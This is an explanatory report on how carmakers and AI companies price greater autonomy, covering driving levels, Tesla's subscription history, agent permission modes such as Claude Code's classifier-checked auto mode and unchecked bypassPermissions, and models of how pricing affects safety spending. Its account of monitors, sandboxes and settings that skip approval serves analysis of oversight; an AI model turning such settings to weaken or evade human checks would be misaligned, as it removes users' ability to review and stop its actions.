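# Charging more for greater AI autonomy: pricing practice and its effect on safety incentives

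## What an autonomy tier is and why its price could affect safety

Carmakers and AI companies sell products that do part of a person's work, and some charge more for versions that need less supervision. Every Tesla, for example, comes with cruise control that holds a speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, according to *About Self-Driving*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual. For a monthly fee, the owner can add Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with which the same car steers, changes lanes and handles junctions while the driver watches. Tesla also runs some of its Model Y cars as driverless taxis and charges passengers by the ride. InsideEVs reported that since January 2026 a few of these taxis have carried members of the public without a safety monitor on board.

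Model Y owners cannot yet buy the driverless version for their own cars. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2026 that it would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the offer covers only cars that owners place in Tesla's taxi fleet, and only inside the zones the fleet already serves. A private buyer who wants a driverless Tesla sooner has to order the Cybercab, which normally has no steering wheel or pedals and does not run without a subscription.

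An autonomy tier is a version of a product that costs more, or comes only with a more expensive plan, because the machine does more without a human's approval or attention. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a supervised tier because the driver must watch the machine and step in when needed. A driverless ride is an unsupervised tier because the customer doesn't have to watch, at least under stated conditions. With this kind of pricing, a company earns more when its customers supervise the machine less. That could reward the company for taking risks, or it could fund the work that makes supervision unnecessary.

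### The driving levels

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the usual scale for cars. It defines six levels by what the human and the system each do in the driving. For most purposes, it is enough to know who must watch the road and who must take over when the system cannot continue. Most of the examples below come from SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

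| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver is already driving | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver | Driver, at any moment | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Driver | Driver, at any moment | Adaptive cruise control and lane centering together |
| 3 | System | Driver, when the system asks | A "traffic jam chauffeur" |
| 4 | System | No human, within set conditions | A local driverless taxi |
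| 5 | System | No human, in any conditions | The same taxi with no limits on where it can go |

The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for pricing. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the human must be available on request. Mercedes-Benz began offering a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, to American consumers in late 2023, according to the transport consultancy Kittelson. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* advertises the company's software as able to drive "almost anywhere", but the software is still Level 2 because the person in the driver's seat must supervise throughout, as InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* explains. The public guide on NHTSA's website describes Level 4 cars as unavailable to consumers, which was true until Tesla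 opened Cybercab orders in November 2026.

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer several levels. It also describes an expected role rather than what anyone does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Assessing how well drivers perform their role and how well the machine drives requires separate measurements.

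### Levels for agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. Here the user's attention mostly takes the form of permission prompts, which are requests to approve one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has several settings that differ in how often these appear. As Anthropic's documentation describes them:

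- In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- In plan mode it reads, explores and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan.
- In auto mode an automated action check takes the user's place. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous or beyond what the user asked for.
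- In the mode with the telling name "bypassPermissions", almost everything runs with no check at all.

Auto mode has no exact counterpart among the levels of driving automation, because a classifier monitors the work, rather than the user or the system doing it. Like Level 3, though, it can hand control back to the human. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

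People who supervise AI agents, like drivers, don't always do what their role requires. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The company suspects that users approve prompts out of habit. Some of the gap must also arise because most prompts concern harmless commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a general scale with five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. To show that the level is a choice, they vary it while keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

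At Level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked. At Level 2 the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. At Level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about which literature to pursue; the user can ask for changes but may not be able to take over. At Level 4 the agent returns to the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs the user to sign off on something consequential. At Level 5 the agent delivers a finished report, and the user's only control while it works is an emergency off-switch.

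Claude Code's settings fit this scale loosely. Auto mode is close to the approver level and plan mode to the consultant level, although a user can edit the plan directly, which is a Level 2 trait. Approving every command falls well below the approver level, because Feng and colleagues reserve "approver" for a user the agent rarely contacts. Even bypassPermissions is below Level 5, because the user can switch modes mid-session.

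Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" is the AI's role at Level 2. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build in-house, adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues and traces this family of scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. A vendor's "Level 3 agent" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale the vendor is using.

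### What a higher price buys

Autonomy is distinct from capability, which is how good the system is at the task. Morris and colleagues link the two and expect higher autonomy to arrive as capability grows. Feng and colleagues separate them, since a very capable agent can stop for approval at every step and a weak one can run alone on a simple job. The test they propose separates the two less clearly than their definition does. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and evaluators then add human help round by round until it passes a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. A weaker model will need more help, so the test will rate it as less autonomous even if its developer designed it never to ask the user for anything.

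Autonomy also differs from quantity of use, since a person can run a closely supervised agent all day or an unsupervised one for a minute. What an agent can access matters as much as how often it asks for approval. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised for weeks, so it has a lot of autonomy but can do very little. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system's design determines whether a human must approve an action, but whether the action can be reversed depends on the action itself.

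More expensive products tend to change several of these at once, so their price is rarely the price of autonomy alone. Tesla charges $99 a month for its supervised system and $299 for the Cybercab, but the $200 difference isn't just the price of relieving a driver of watching, because the cars and the places they can drive also differ. The supervised system works on most roads, while Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the Cybercab drives itself only in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. Software plans also bundle autonomy with other features. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 on the Team plan alone (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), so for a short while customers could get it only by buying everything else in that plan. It is now available on all plans, but Anthropic still does not support it on older models, which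 ties autonomy to capability.

Isolating the price of autonomy would require comparing what customers pay for the same AI system and the same amount of use when only the level of supervision differs. Claude Code currently offers something fairly close to this comparison. Manual and auto mode cost the same on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

### Flat, usage-based and outcome-based prices

A flat fee does not change with use. It can be a one-time or recurring payment. TechRadar's *Tesla just switched to a Netflix-style subscription model for Full Self-Driving* reported the end of Tesla's one-time purchase option, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* now lists only the monthly price. A usage-based price rises with each mile, action or token (a small chunk of text that AI companies use to measure usage). An outcome-based price, such as a fee for each customer complaint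 an agent resolves, is charged only when the product completes the task to an agreed standard.

The form of the price affects how much people use a product, and through that how many accidents there are. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works this out for an AI company that supplies a model to *m* competing firms. Let *c* be a firm's own cost per unit of output, *w* the cost of running the model for that unit, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the firms' products are. When the firms are identical, Tsoy's equilibrium reduces to an output per firm of

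- (1 − *c* − *t*) / (2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)) if the firm pays a fee *t* per unit of use;
- (1 − *c* − *w*) / (2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)) if it pays the running cost plus a fixed subscription.

The second expression does not include the subscription fee because, once a firm has paid it, the fee gives no reason to use the AI less. A fee per token, by contrast, discourages every additional use. With invented numbers (two firms, *γ* = 0.5, *c* = 0.3, *w* = 0.1, *t* = 0.3), output is 0.16 under the usage fee and 0.24 under the subscription, which is 50% higher. Tsoy also assumes that accidents rise in proportion to tokens, so for a given amount of safety training, the subscription also leads to 50% more accidents. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. It is theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect in this market.

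Under Tsoy's subscription, the user still pays the running cost, but a consumer's flat fee covers it. Each extra hour the agent runs then costs the vendor money, whereas under a usage-based price it earns the vendor money. Under outcome-based pricing, the vendor bears the cost of failed work, but only if the agreed standard counts it as a failure. For example, if an agent resolves a customer's complaint but leaks the customer's address in the process, the vendor may still collect its fee.

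A vendor charges directly for autonomy when the less supervised version has its own price, as with Tesla's subscription. It charges indirectly when that version costs nothing extra but leads customers to spend more on something else. Auto mode may be an example of indirect charging. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped billing subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens that the classifier uses, and announced that auto mode would become their default. Anthropic says the setting lets Claude work alone for longer, and that Team and Enterprise customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes, though those customers may have been busier to begin with. Longer runs use more tokens, which brings in money from customers who pay by the token and could push subscribers toward larger plans. The effect on subscribers is an inference, and Anthropic has not published how auto mode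 affects its revenue.

### Who bears the harm

Third-party harm is harm to people who neither sold nor bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car or a patient whose records an agent posts online. These people had no say in the buyer's decision to pay for less supervision. The vendor's liability share is the fraction of a product's total harm that the vendor ends up paying for. If a crash does $1 million of harm and the carmaker pays $200,000, its share is 0.2, and the owner, the insurers and the victim bear the rest.

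Suppose a less supervised version earns a company an extra $3 million and adds $10 million of expected harm. If the company bears a 0.2 share of that harm, it pays $2 million and still gains $1 million. If the new version is instead safer than the humans it replaces and prevents $10 million of harm, the company saves only $2 million. A low share therefore weakens both the penalty for a dangerous product and the reward for a safe one.

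In Tsoy's basic model, the AI supplier bears no share of accident costs but still has a reason to invest in safety, because the firms that do bear them will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. This incentive covers only harm that leads to lost reputation or a penalty for those firms. Other harm to outsiders reduces neither the firms' profits nor the supplier's.

Price could affect safety through release timing, liability, user oversight and safety spending. A company that can charge for an unsupervised tier loses revenue every month it delays release, but could lose customers if it launches a product that fails. A vendor that tells customers they need not watch the product may have to cover more of the cost of accidents, and may include that cost in the price. People who have paid to be relieved of a task might watch less closely than the product still requires, or the vendor might replace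 their oversight with a better check. It is unclear whether the extra revenue goes into testing and safeguards or whether customers have to buy those separately.

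## What carmakers charge for driving autonomy

In late 2026, carmakers mostly sell driving autonomy in supervised tiers, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads but require them to keep watching. Tesla has priced one unsupervised tier for private buyers, the Cybercab, and both Tesla and GM have announced others without giving prices. The prices below are in US dollars, each with the date it applied, because some are much more recent than others.

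| System | Level | What the driver must do | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cruise control | 1 | Steer and watch the road | Included | January 2026 |
| BYD God's Eye, basic version | 2 | Watch the road | Included | February 2025 |
| GM Super Cruise | 2 | Watch the road; hands free on mapped highways | Three years included, then $25 a month | 2024 |
| Ford BlueCruise | 2 | Watch the road; hands free on mapped highways | $49.99 a month, $495 a year or $2,495 once | October 2024 |
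| Rivian Autonomy+ | 2 | Watch the road; hands free where lane markings are clear | $49.99 a month or $2,500 once | December 2025 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 2 | Watch the road; hands free on any road | $99 a month | October 2026 |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro | 2 | Watch the road; a hand on the wheel in cities | $3,950 for three years; US launch in 2027 | January 2026 |
| Tesla Cybercab | 4 | Nothing, inside Tesla's zones | $299 a month, plus $29,990 for the car | November 2026 |
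| Tesla driverless software for customers' cars | 4 | Nothing, inside Tesla's taxi zones | Not announced; due in 2027 | October 2026 |
| GM "eyes-off" driving | Disputed | Need not watch on highways | Not announced; due in 2028 | October 2026 |

The GM, Ford, Rivian and BYD prices are those the companies had announced by the dates shown, and some may have changed since. Tesla's $99 is more recent. Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* gave it as the current US price on 21 October 2026. Tesla lists different prices abroad, such as 149 Australian dollars a month in Australia, or 75 for owners who already have the older Enhanced Autopilot package.

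### Paying for Level 2, or getting it free

BYD, the Chinese carmaker, announced in February 2025 that it would fit God's Eye, its driver-assistance system, across its range without raising prices, including on the Seagull hatchback, which then started at 69,800 yuan (a little under $10,000). The basic version covers highway driving and parking. At launch, BYD offered the version that could drive through cities only on more expensive models, so customers paid for more automation through the price of the car.

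Tesla sells its package separately in the same market. According to *特斯拉FSD 6.4万买断或将取消，海外改按月订阅* (人间百味集, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina, Tesla's Chinese website still offered the package for outright purchase at 64,000 yuan on 5 December 2026. That is more than 90% of the price of a Seagull in early 2025. Tesla's package is meant for city streets as well as highways, so it isn't equivalent to the Seagull's system, but both leave the driver responsible for watching the road.

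Some carmakers also include Level 2 assistance in the price of cars sold in the United States. Toyota's RAV4 has automatic steering as standard and costs about $20,000 less than a Premium Model Y, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla nixes free Autopilot before increasing FSD subscription price*. The Autopian noted that Hyundai includes its highway assistant on the SEL and higher versions of two electric cars, while Mercedes charges extra for similar features.

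Mercedes charges more for each step up in driving assistance on the CLA, its small electric sedan. Every CLA comes with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead, according to Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever*. The MB.Drive Assist package adds lane centering and automated lane changes. MB.Drive Assist Pro adds city driving, including at stop signs and traffic lights, for another $2,000. Since Pro costs $3,950, the middle package must cost about $1,950.

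Even a customer who buys the top option on this list still has to watch the road. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that Mercedes lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways at up to 85 miles per hour. In cities the company requires a hand on the wheel, though the car enforces this loosely. Hogan, in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro. It's Like Tesla FSD*, often went about five minutes without having to touch the wheel on a demonstration drive through San Francisco. The extra $2,000 therefore buys help on more of the journey but hardly changes the driver's duty.

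The $3,950 price dates from the start of 2026, when *Mercedes to Offer Autonomous Driving Tech for US City Streets* (Sriram, 2026) reported a launch later that year. In November, Hogan wrote that Mercedes had not announced a price. Mercedes-Benz now says on its page *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* that American and German sales will come in the first half of 2027, but it lists no price. If the $3,950 price holds, the system will cost about $110 a month, slightly more than Tesla charges.

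### Tesla's prices since 2016

Tesla has sold its most advanced driving package for ten years, long enough to compare the price with what the software could do. It first offered Full Self-Driving in October 2016 for $3,000, on top of a $5,000 package called Enhanced Autopilot. Buyers paid before the car could drive itself, and Tesla said the feature would depend on further testing and regulators' approval.

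Tesla later made basic steering assistance standard and raised the price of the full package. The price rose from $8,000 to $10,000 in October 2020 and to $12,000 on 17 January 2022. It peaked at $15,000 in late 2022, according to TFLcar's *Tesla Will Stop Selling Full Self-Driving After February 14*.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly urged customers to buy early because the price would rise as the software improved, but the price sometimes rose without the improvements. Hetzner (2022) reported in *Tesla fans start to doubt Elon Musk after latest price hike* that Tesla had justified the 2020 increase with automatic steering on city streets, which most buyers still did not have in January 2022. American customers had gained no other new features in the meantime. The system was Level 2 before and after each increase. Gary Black, an investor who favored Tesla, asked why the company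 didn't delay the 2022 increase until the system reached Level 4, given that fewer than 15% of buyers were choosing the system.

Tesla then cut the price to $12,000 in September 2023 and to $8,000 in April 2024. That month it also cut the monthly subscription, which it had introduced in 2021, from $199 to $99. In dollar terms, the $8,000 price matched what the two packages had cost together in 2016, although the software was much better. Hogan writes that the system has improved rapidly since Tesla rebuilt it around a single neural network.

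For a while, Tesla cut the price of its driving software even as the software became more capable. One explanation is that buyers at $15,000 were paying partly for the prospect of driverless operation, and would pay less for it as Tesla missed its own dates, such as Musk's prediction of a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Weak demand or a plan to sell more subscriptions could also explain the cuts, and the price history alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

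In January 2026 Tesla stopped giving buyers of new cars free Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane and had been included under the name Autopilot. Notebookcheck reported on 23 January that new cars would now come only with cruise control. A driver who wants only lane centering on the highway has to pay $99 a month for the whole supervised driving system.

The monthly fee stayed at $99, but it now covers a larger step up in automation. Before the change, it upgraded a car from highway steering to a system that also handles junctions. Now it upgrades a car from cruise control to that system, with no option in between. Some owners have asked Tesla for a cheaper tier with fewer features, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers the company.

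This also makes it harder to tell how much customers value autonomy. Stumpf reported that 75% of Tesla's North American deliveries included the supervised system in the third quarter of 2026, up from 55% in the second. Some of those buyers may have wanted only the steering that used to be free. Tesla's worldwide total of 1.74 million "subscriptions" is no clearer a measure. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, pointed out that it includes people who bought the package outright.

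Tesla stopped selling its FSD package outright in the United States after 14 February 2026, and in other countries at different times. Its Korean branch planned to end the 9.04-million-won purchase option on 10 August and charge about 150,000 won a month instead, according to 권 (2026), in *904만원 내던 테슬라 FSD, 월 15만원 구독제로 바뀐다*. In China, the end of outright purchase was still a rumor in early December.

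### Musk on price and supervision

On 23 January 2026, Musk wrote that the $99 fee for the supervised system would rise as its capabilities improved, and that the "massive value jump" would come when the occupant could use a phone or sleep for the entire ride. In other words, he expects customers to pay somewhat more for a better supervised system and far more for one they don't have to supervise.

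Musk has said similar things for years. In May 2020 he wrote that the price would keep rising as the software approached full self-driving with regulatory approval, and that it would then probably be worth more than $100,000. The price rose to $15,000 by late 2022 but fell to $8,000 by April 2024. His latest prediction had also not come true nine months later, when the fee was still $99.

Musk's statement is still unusually direct evidence of how a seller thinks about autonomy tiers. He named relief from supervision as the main source of value, ahead of better driving under supervision. His statement does not establish what customers would pay. He gave no figure for the unsupervised tier, and Teslarati's suggestion that the fee would reach at least $150 was a guess.

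### Buying once or paying monthly

In the last few weeks before the purchase option ended, American customers could pay either $8,000 once or $99 a month. The purchase price equals 80.8 monthly payments, so a subscriber would have paid more than a buyer after 81 months, or six years and nine months. TFLcar rounds the 80.8 down to 80.

The calculation leaves out interest and price changes, which pull in opposite directions:

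- If the customer could have earned 5% a year on the $8,000, the subscription stays cheaper for a little over eight years.
- If Tesla raised the fee to $150 after the first year, the subscriber would overtake the buyer in month 58.

Tesla's 2024 price cuts had already made subscribing more attractive relative to buying. At the earlier prices of $12,000 to buy or $199 a month to subscribe, the break-even point was 61 months. At the Korean prices, it is also about 60 months.

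Both versions of the sum compare slightly different products, though. The outright buyer paid for today's supervised system and whatever Tesla might later add to it, while a subscriber pays for one month at a time. Many outright buyers expected their purchase to include driverless operation, and Teslarati reported that some now fear they will have to pay again for it. Owners of cars with Tesla's older computer also worry about upgrades. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that shareholders asked about upgrades for those cars ahead of the October 2026 call, and that the company skipped the question while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027.

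A subscription frees the seller from that kind of long promise, but it also takes away the money up front. A company that sells the package for $8,000 keeps the money if the owner tries the system twice and never uses it again. A company that charges monthly has to persuade the owner to keep paying. Suppose a share *q* of subscribers cancels each month and the fee is *f*. The average subscriber then stays for 1/*q* months and pays *f*/*q* in total. With a fee of $99 and invented cancellation rates:

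- At 2% a month, the average subscriber pays $4,950.
- At 3% a month, the average subscriber pays $3,300.
- To bring in $8,000, the company would have to keep cancellations down to about 1.2% a month.

If a frightening near-miss or news of a crash raised cancellations from 2% to 3%, the company would lose a third of its expected income from each subscriber. That gives it a reason to fix dangerous behavior in cars it sold years ago. But customers can also cancel because the car keeps reminding them to watch the road, so a monthly fee also gives the company a reason to remove safety features that annoy subscribers. Cancellation rates by reason would help show which effect is larger, but Tesla does not publish them.

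Tesla can also change the price and available features after the sale, according to its Australian subscription page. The page also sets out the penalty for inattention. If a driver ignores several warnings, the system switches off for the rest of the trip and records a "strikeout". After three or five strikeouts, depending on the car, Tesla suspends the feature for a week.

Tesla could rewrite those rules for outright buyers too, since it updates its cars' software remotely. With a subscription, it could also raise the fee on the same day it tells existing owners that they may look at their phones. Outright buyers have already paid, so Tesla could earn more from them only by selling the new permission as a separate product. The Cybercab contract goes further by letting Tesla change the areas where the owner's car may operate, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind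 a $299 Monthly Subscription*.

Other carmakers have good reason to want subscription income. GM keeps 70 cents of every subscription dollar and 4 cents of every dollar from selling a car, according to Carscoops' *GM Keeps 70 Cents Of Every Subscription Dollar And Just 4 Cents* (2026). At those margins, a driver who pays $25 a month for Super Cruise brings in as much profit in a year as about $5,250 of car sales. The 70-cent figure is for GM's subscriptions overall, so the margin on Super Cruise could differ.

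### Whether the price rises with the level

Tesla charges more for greater autonomy. It includes Level 1 for free, and charges $99 a month for Level 2 and $299 for Level 4. The pattern is much weaker across the industry. Level 2 systems range from free to about $110 a month, although they all require the driver to watch the road.

Prices for paid Level 2 systems follow the kinds of road the systems can handle more closely than what the driver must do. GM and Ford charge $25 to $50 a month for hands-free driving on mapped highways. Tesla charges, and Mercedes planned to charge, roughly twice as much as Ford for systems that also handle city junctions. Mercedes requires more of drivers in cities than Tesla, which lets them take their hands off the wheel anywhere, but Mercedes's planned price was slightly higher. Competition probably affects prices too. BYD includes highway assistance on a $10,000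 car, which makes it harder for rivals in China to charge for the same feature.

Only one priced product shows what carmakers charge for the step from supervised to unsupervised driving, and the $200 difference between Tesla's two subscriptions covers more than the change in supervision. Customers also don't always buy systems that need less supervision. Mercedes came to regret rushing its Level 3 system, which Bierenkoven attributes to customers not wanting it at the time.

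GM may be a better comparison. Its eyes-off system is due in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and will start on highways, where GM's Super Cruise already works. The main difference for drivers is that Super Cruise lets them look away from the road only briefly, and the new system removes that limit (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label that earlier coverage gave the system and says GM wants a car that can operate safely without continuous supervision.

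GM plans to extend the system to gasoline SUVs, pickups and crossovers. Compton (2026), in *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*, reports that software could become a growing source of revenue for the company. If GM offers both systems on the same vehicle, the price difference would show more closely than anything on sale today what a carmaker charges for not having to watch the road. That difference would still include the cost of some hardware, since the test vehicles carry lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and backup steering and braking. GM expects drivers to pay for automated driving but has not said how much.

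## What AI companies charge for agent autonomy

Unlike Tesla, AI companies rarely charge separately for autonomy. They tend to release a new agent on their more expensive plans and extend it to the $20 plan some months later. After that, they earn more from autonomy mainly because an agent that works for longer uses more tokens. The settings that control how often an agent stops for approval usually cost nothing extra.

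### New agents on expensive plans

OpenAI released its browsing agent Operator on 23 January 2025. At first, it was available only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a plan that cost $200 a month according to Verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in its own browser to do jobs such as ordering groceries.

The $200 plan gave subscribers early access to Operator, but the agent still needed a lot of supervision. OpenAI trained it to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and to hand over the browser when a site required a password or card number. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work.

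In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it offered to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro. Pro subscribers got 400 agent messages a month and other paying users got 40, according to MacRumors (2025). Plus cost $20 a month and Pro cost $200, so the fee on either plan came to 50 cents per included agent message. Operator had required a Pro subscription when it launched six months earlier, but Pro subscribers were now paying for more use of the agent rather than for access to it.

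Google did something similar in May 2025, when it offered its browsing agent, Project Mariner, on a new top plan at $249.99 a month.

OpenAI has since repeated the pattern with agents that need less attention. On 9 July 2026, it released ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks across a user's apps and files, giving Pro, Enterprise and education customers access before Plus and Business customers. On 29 September, it released Dots, first on the Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Dots as always-on assistants that keep working after the user closes the chat, each with its own cloud computer and browser.

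Nine weeks later, OpenAI extended dots to Plus, and the lowest monthly price for an individual plan with dots fell from $100 to $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also lists the cheaper of the two Business plans as including them. A dot can browse, send emails and make purchases if its owner gives it access to the necessary accounts, so a $20 subscriber can now get more than Operator offered for $200.

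| Agent | First individual plan | Reached the $20 plan | Extra cost of not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, later ChatGPT agent | Pro, $200 a month, January 2025 | July 2025 | $180 a month for about six months |
| Dots | Pro, from $100 a month, September 2026 | December 2026 | $80 a month for about two months |

The last column compares each plan with Plus. It overstates the price of autonomy because Pro subscribers also got more usage and other features.

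OpenAI has given several reasons for starting with expensive plans. For Operator, it cited a "safe and iterative rollout" and said it would widen access once it was confident that the agent was safe and usable at scale. For dots, it talked more about computing costs. Chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it.

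The timing of the wider release fits the cost explanation. In November, OpenAI began sending dots' tasks to cheaper models when they did not need its best one. It then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by OpenAI's measure costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. OpenAI credited such efficiency gains for the move to Plus, but also said that work with Pro users had made dots more reliable. Both improvements came in the same nine weeks, so it is unclear from the dates which one OpenAI was waiting for.

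A high price limits how many people use a new agent, which is useful if the agent might fail. However, it selects people by how much they will pay, and OpenAI calls its Pro users "power users" and "eager early adopters". Such people may find more faults than the average user, but they may also connect the agent to more of their accounts.

### Autonomy as a free setting

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check of the agent's actions. It launched in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, and Anthropic promised it to Enterprise and API customers within days. API customers call the model from their own software and pay by the token. Anthropic advised all users to keep using auto mode in isolated environments.

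Anthropic gave Max subscribers auto mode when it released the model Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another default. In late October, it began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

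Auto mode remained opt-in for longer for enterprise customers, who can spend far more than any individual subscriber, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. For these customers, paying more brought more control over when the agent became more autonomous. Anthropic now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organizations that have applied its configuration for American health-privacy law.

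The early stages didn't follow price closely either. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a record of Anthropic's price list from 22 August 2026, gives these prices:

- Pro costs $20 a month.
- Max starts at $100 a month.
- Team costs $25 a month for a standard seat and $125 for a premium one.
- Enterprise costs $20 a month per seat, plus usage at API rates.

Anthropic gave Team customers auto mode before Max subscribers, even though a standard Team seat cost only $5 more than Pro and Max cost at least four times as much per person as that seat. Anthropic may have preferred to start with customers who had an administrator.

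Anthropic would also have struggled to charge much for auto mode, because Claude Code users could already avoid permission prompts for free. According to Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which runs almost everything unchecked. Compared with that mode, auto mode added a check, so a surcharge would have pushed some customers toward the unchecked setting.

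Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar settings. It works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network connections it can reach. In the usual setting, it asks the user before going outside the sandbox. Users can instead have a second agent review those requests, or let Codex run without approval prompts. According to OpenAI, desktop app users have to enable automatic review and full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. This step is a safeguard and is free.

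The Codex plans differ mainly in how much work they cover and which models they include. In an OpenAI price list from earlier in 2026, the $8 Go plan offered Codex for "lightweight coding tasks", and Pro, starting at $100, had five or twenty times the usage limits of the $20 Plus plan. One difference relates to autonomy, as automatic code review appears only under Plus and higher plans.

Prices for Claude's individual plans also rise in proportion to their weekly allowances, at $20 for each allowance the size of Pro's. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) lists the current prices as $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra. Anthropic sets their weekly allowances at five and ten times that of the $20 Pro plan.

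Verified Ultra accounts don't have the limit that Pro and Max place on how much a subscriber can use in any five hours. This helps someone who wants to leave an agent running all night more than someone who works in short supervised sessions. But Anthropic sells Ultra as extra use, and a person running several supervised sessions at once could also reach the five-hour limit.

The clearest difference on Anthropic's list is between free and paid plans. Pro subscribers can use Claude Code and schedule tasks for Claude, but free users can't do either. GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, made a similar distinction in 2025. According to GitHub's *Enabling Copilot coding agent*, all four paid plans included an agent that could work on a programming task alone and return a draft for review. On the two plans for organizations, an administrator had to enable it first.

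Smaller vendors charge for quantity too. Cursor's three individual plans in 2025, at $20, $60 and $200 a month, differed mostly in how much use of the same agent they allowed. Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin, at $500 a month in December 2024. In April 2025 it cut the entry price to $20 and charged $2.25 for each unit of computing, which it said covered about 15 minutes of work. At that rate, an hour of Devin's work cost about $9, whether or not a person supervised it. Replit also switched in 2025 to prices based on how much effort a request takes.

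### Agents billed by the conversation or action

Companies also buy agents to answer their customers or process their paperwork, and vendors often charge for each unit of work. Salesforce, the customer-management software company, launched its Agentforce agents in October 2024 at $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added a price of 10 cents per action. Under the newer price, a conversation with five actions would cost 50 cents, and one with more than 20 would cost more than $2.

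The change matters for autonomy because the original price applied to conversations, and an agent that updates thousands of records overnight doesn't have any. Charging per action lets Salesforce earn money from that work, though the 10-cent rate included no surcharge for actions that nobody had requested.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building such agents, came closer to charging for work done without a person. Under Microsoft's 2025 rates, a credit cost one cent on the pay-as-you-go plan. An AI-written answer to a person used two credits, and an agent action used five. Microsoft counted a trigger, such as an incoming email that starts the agent, as an action.

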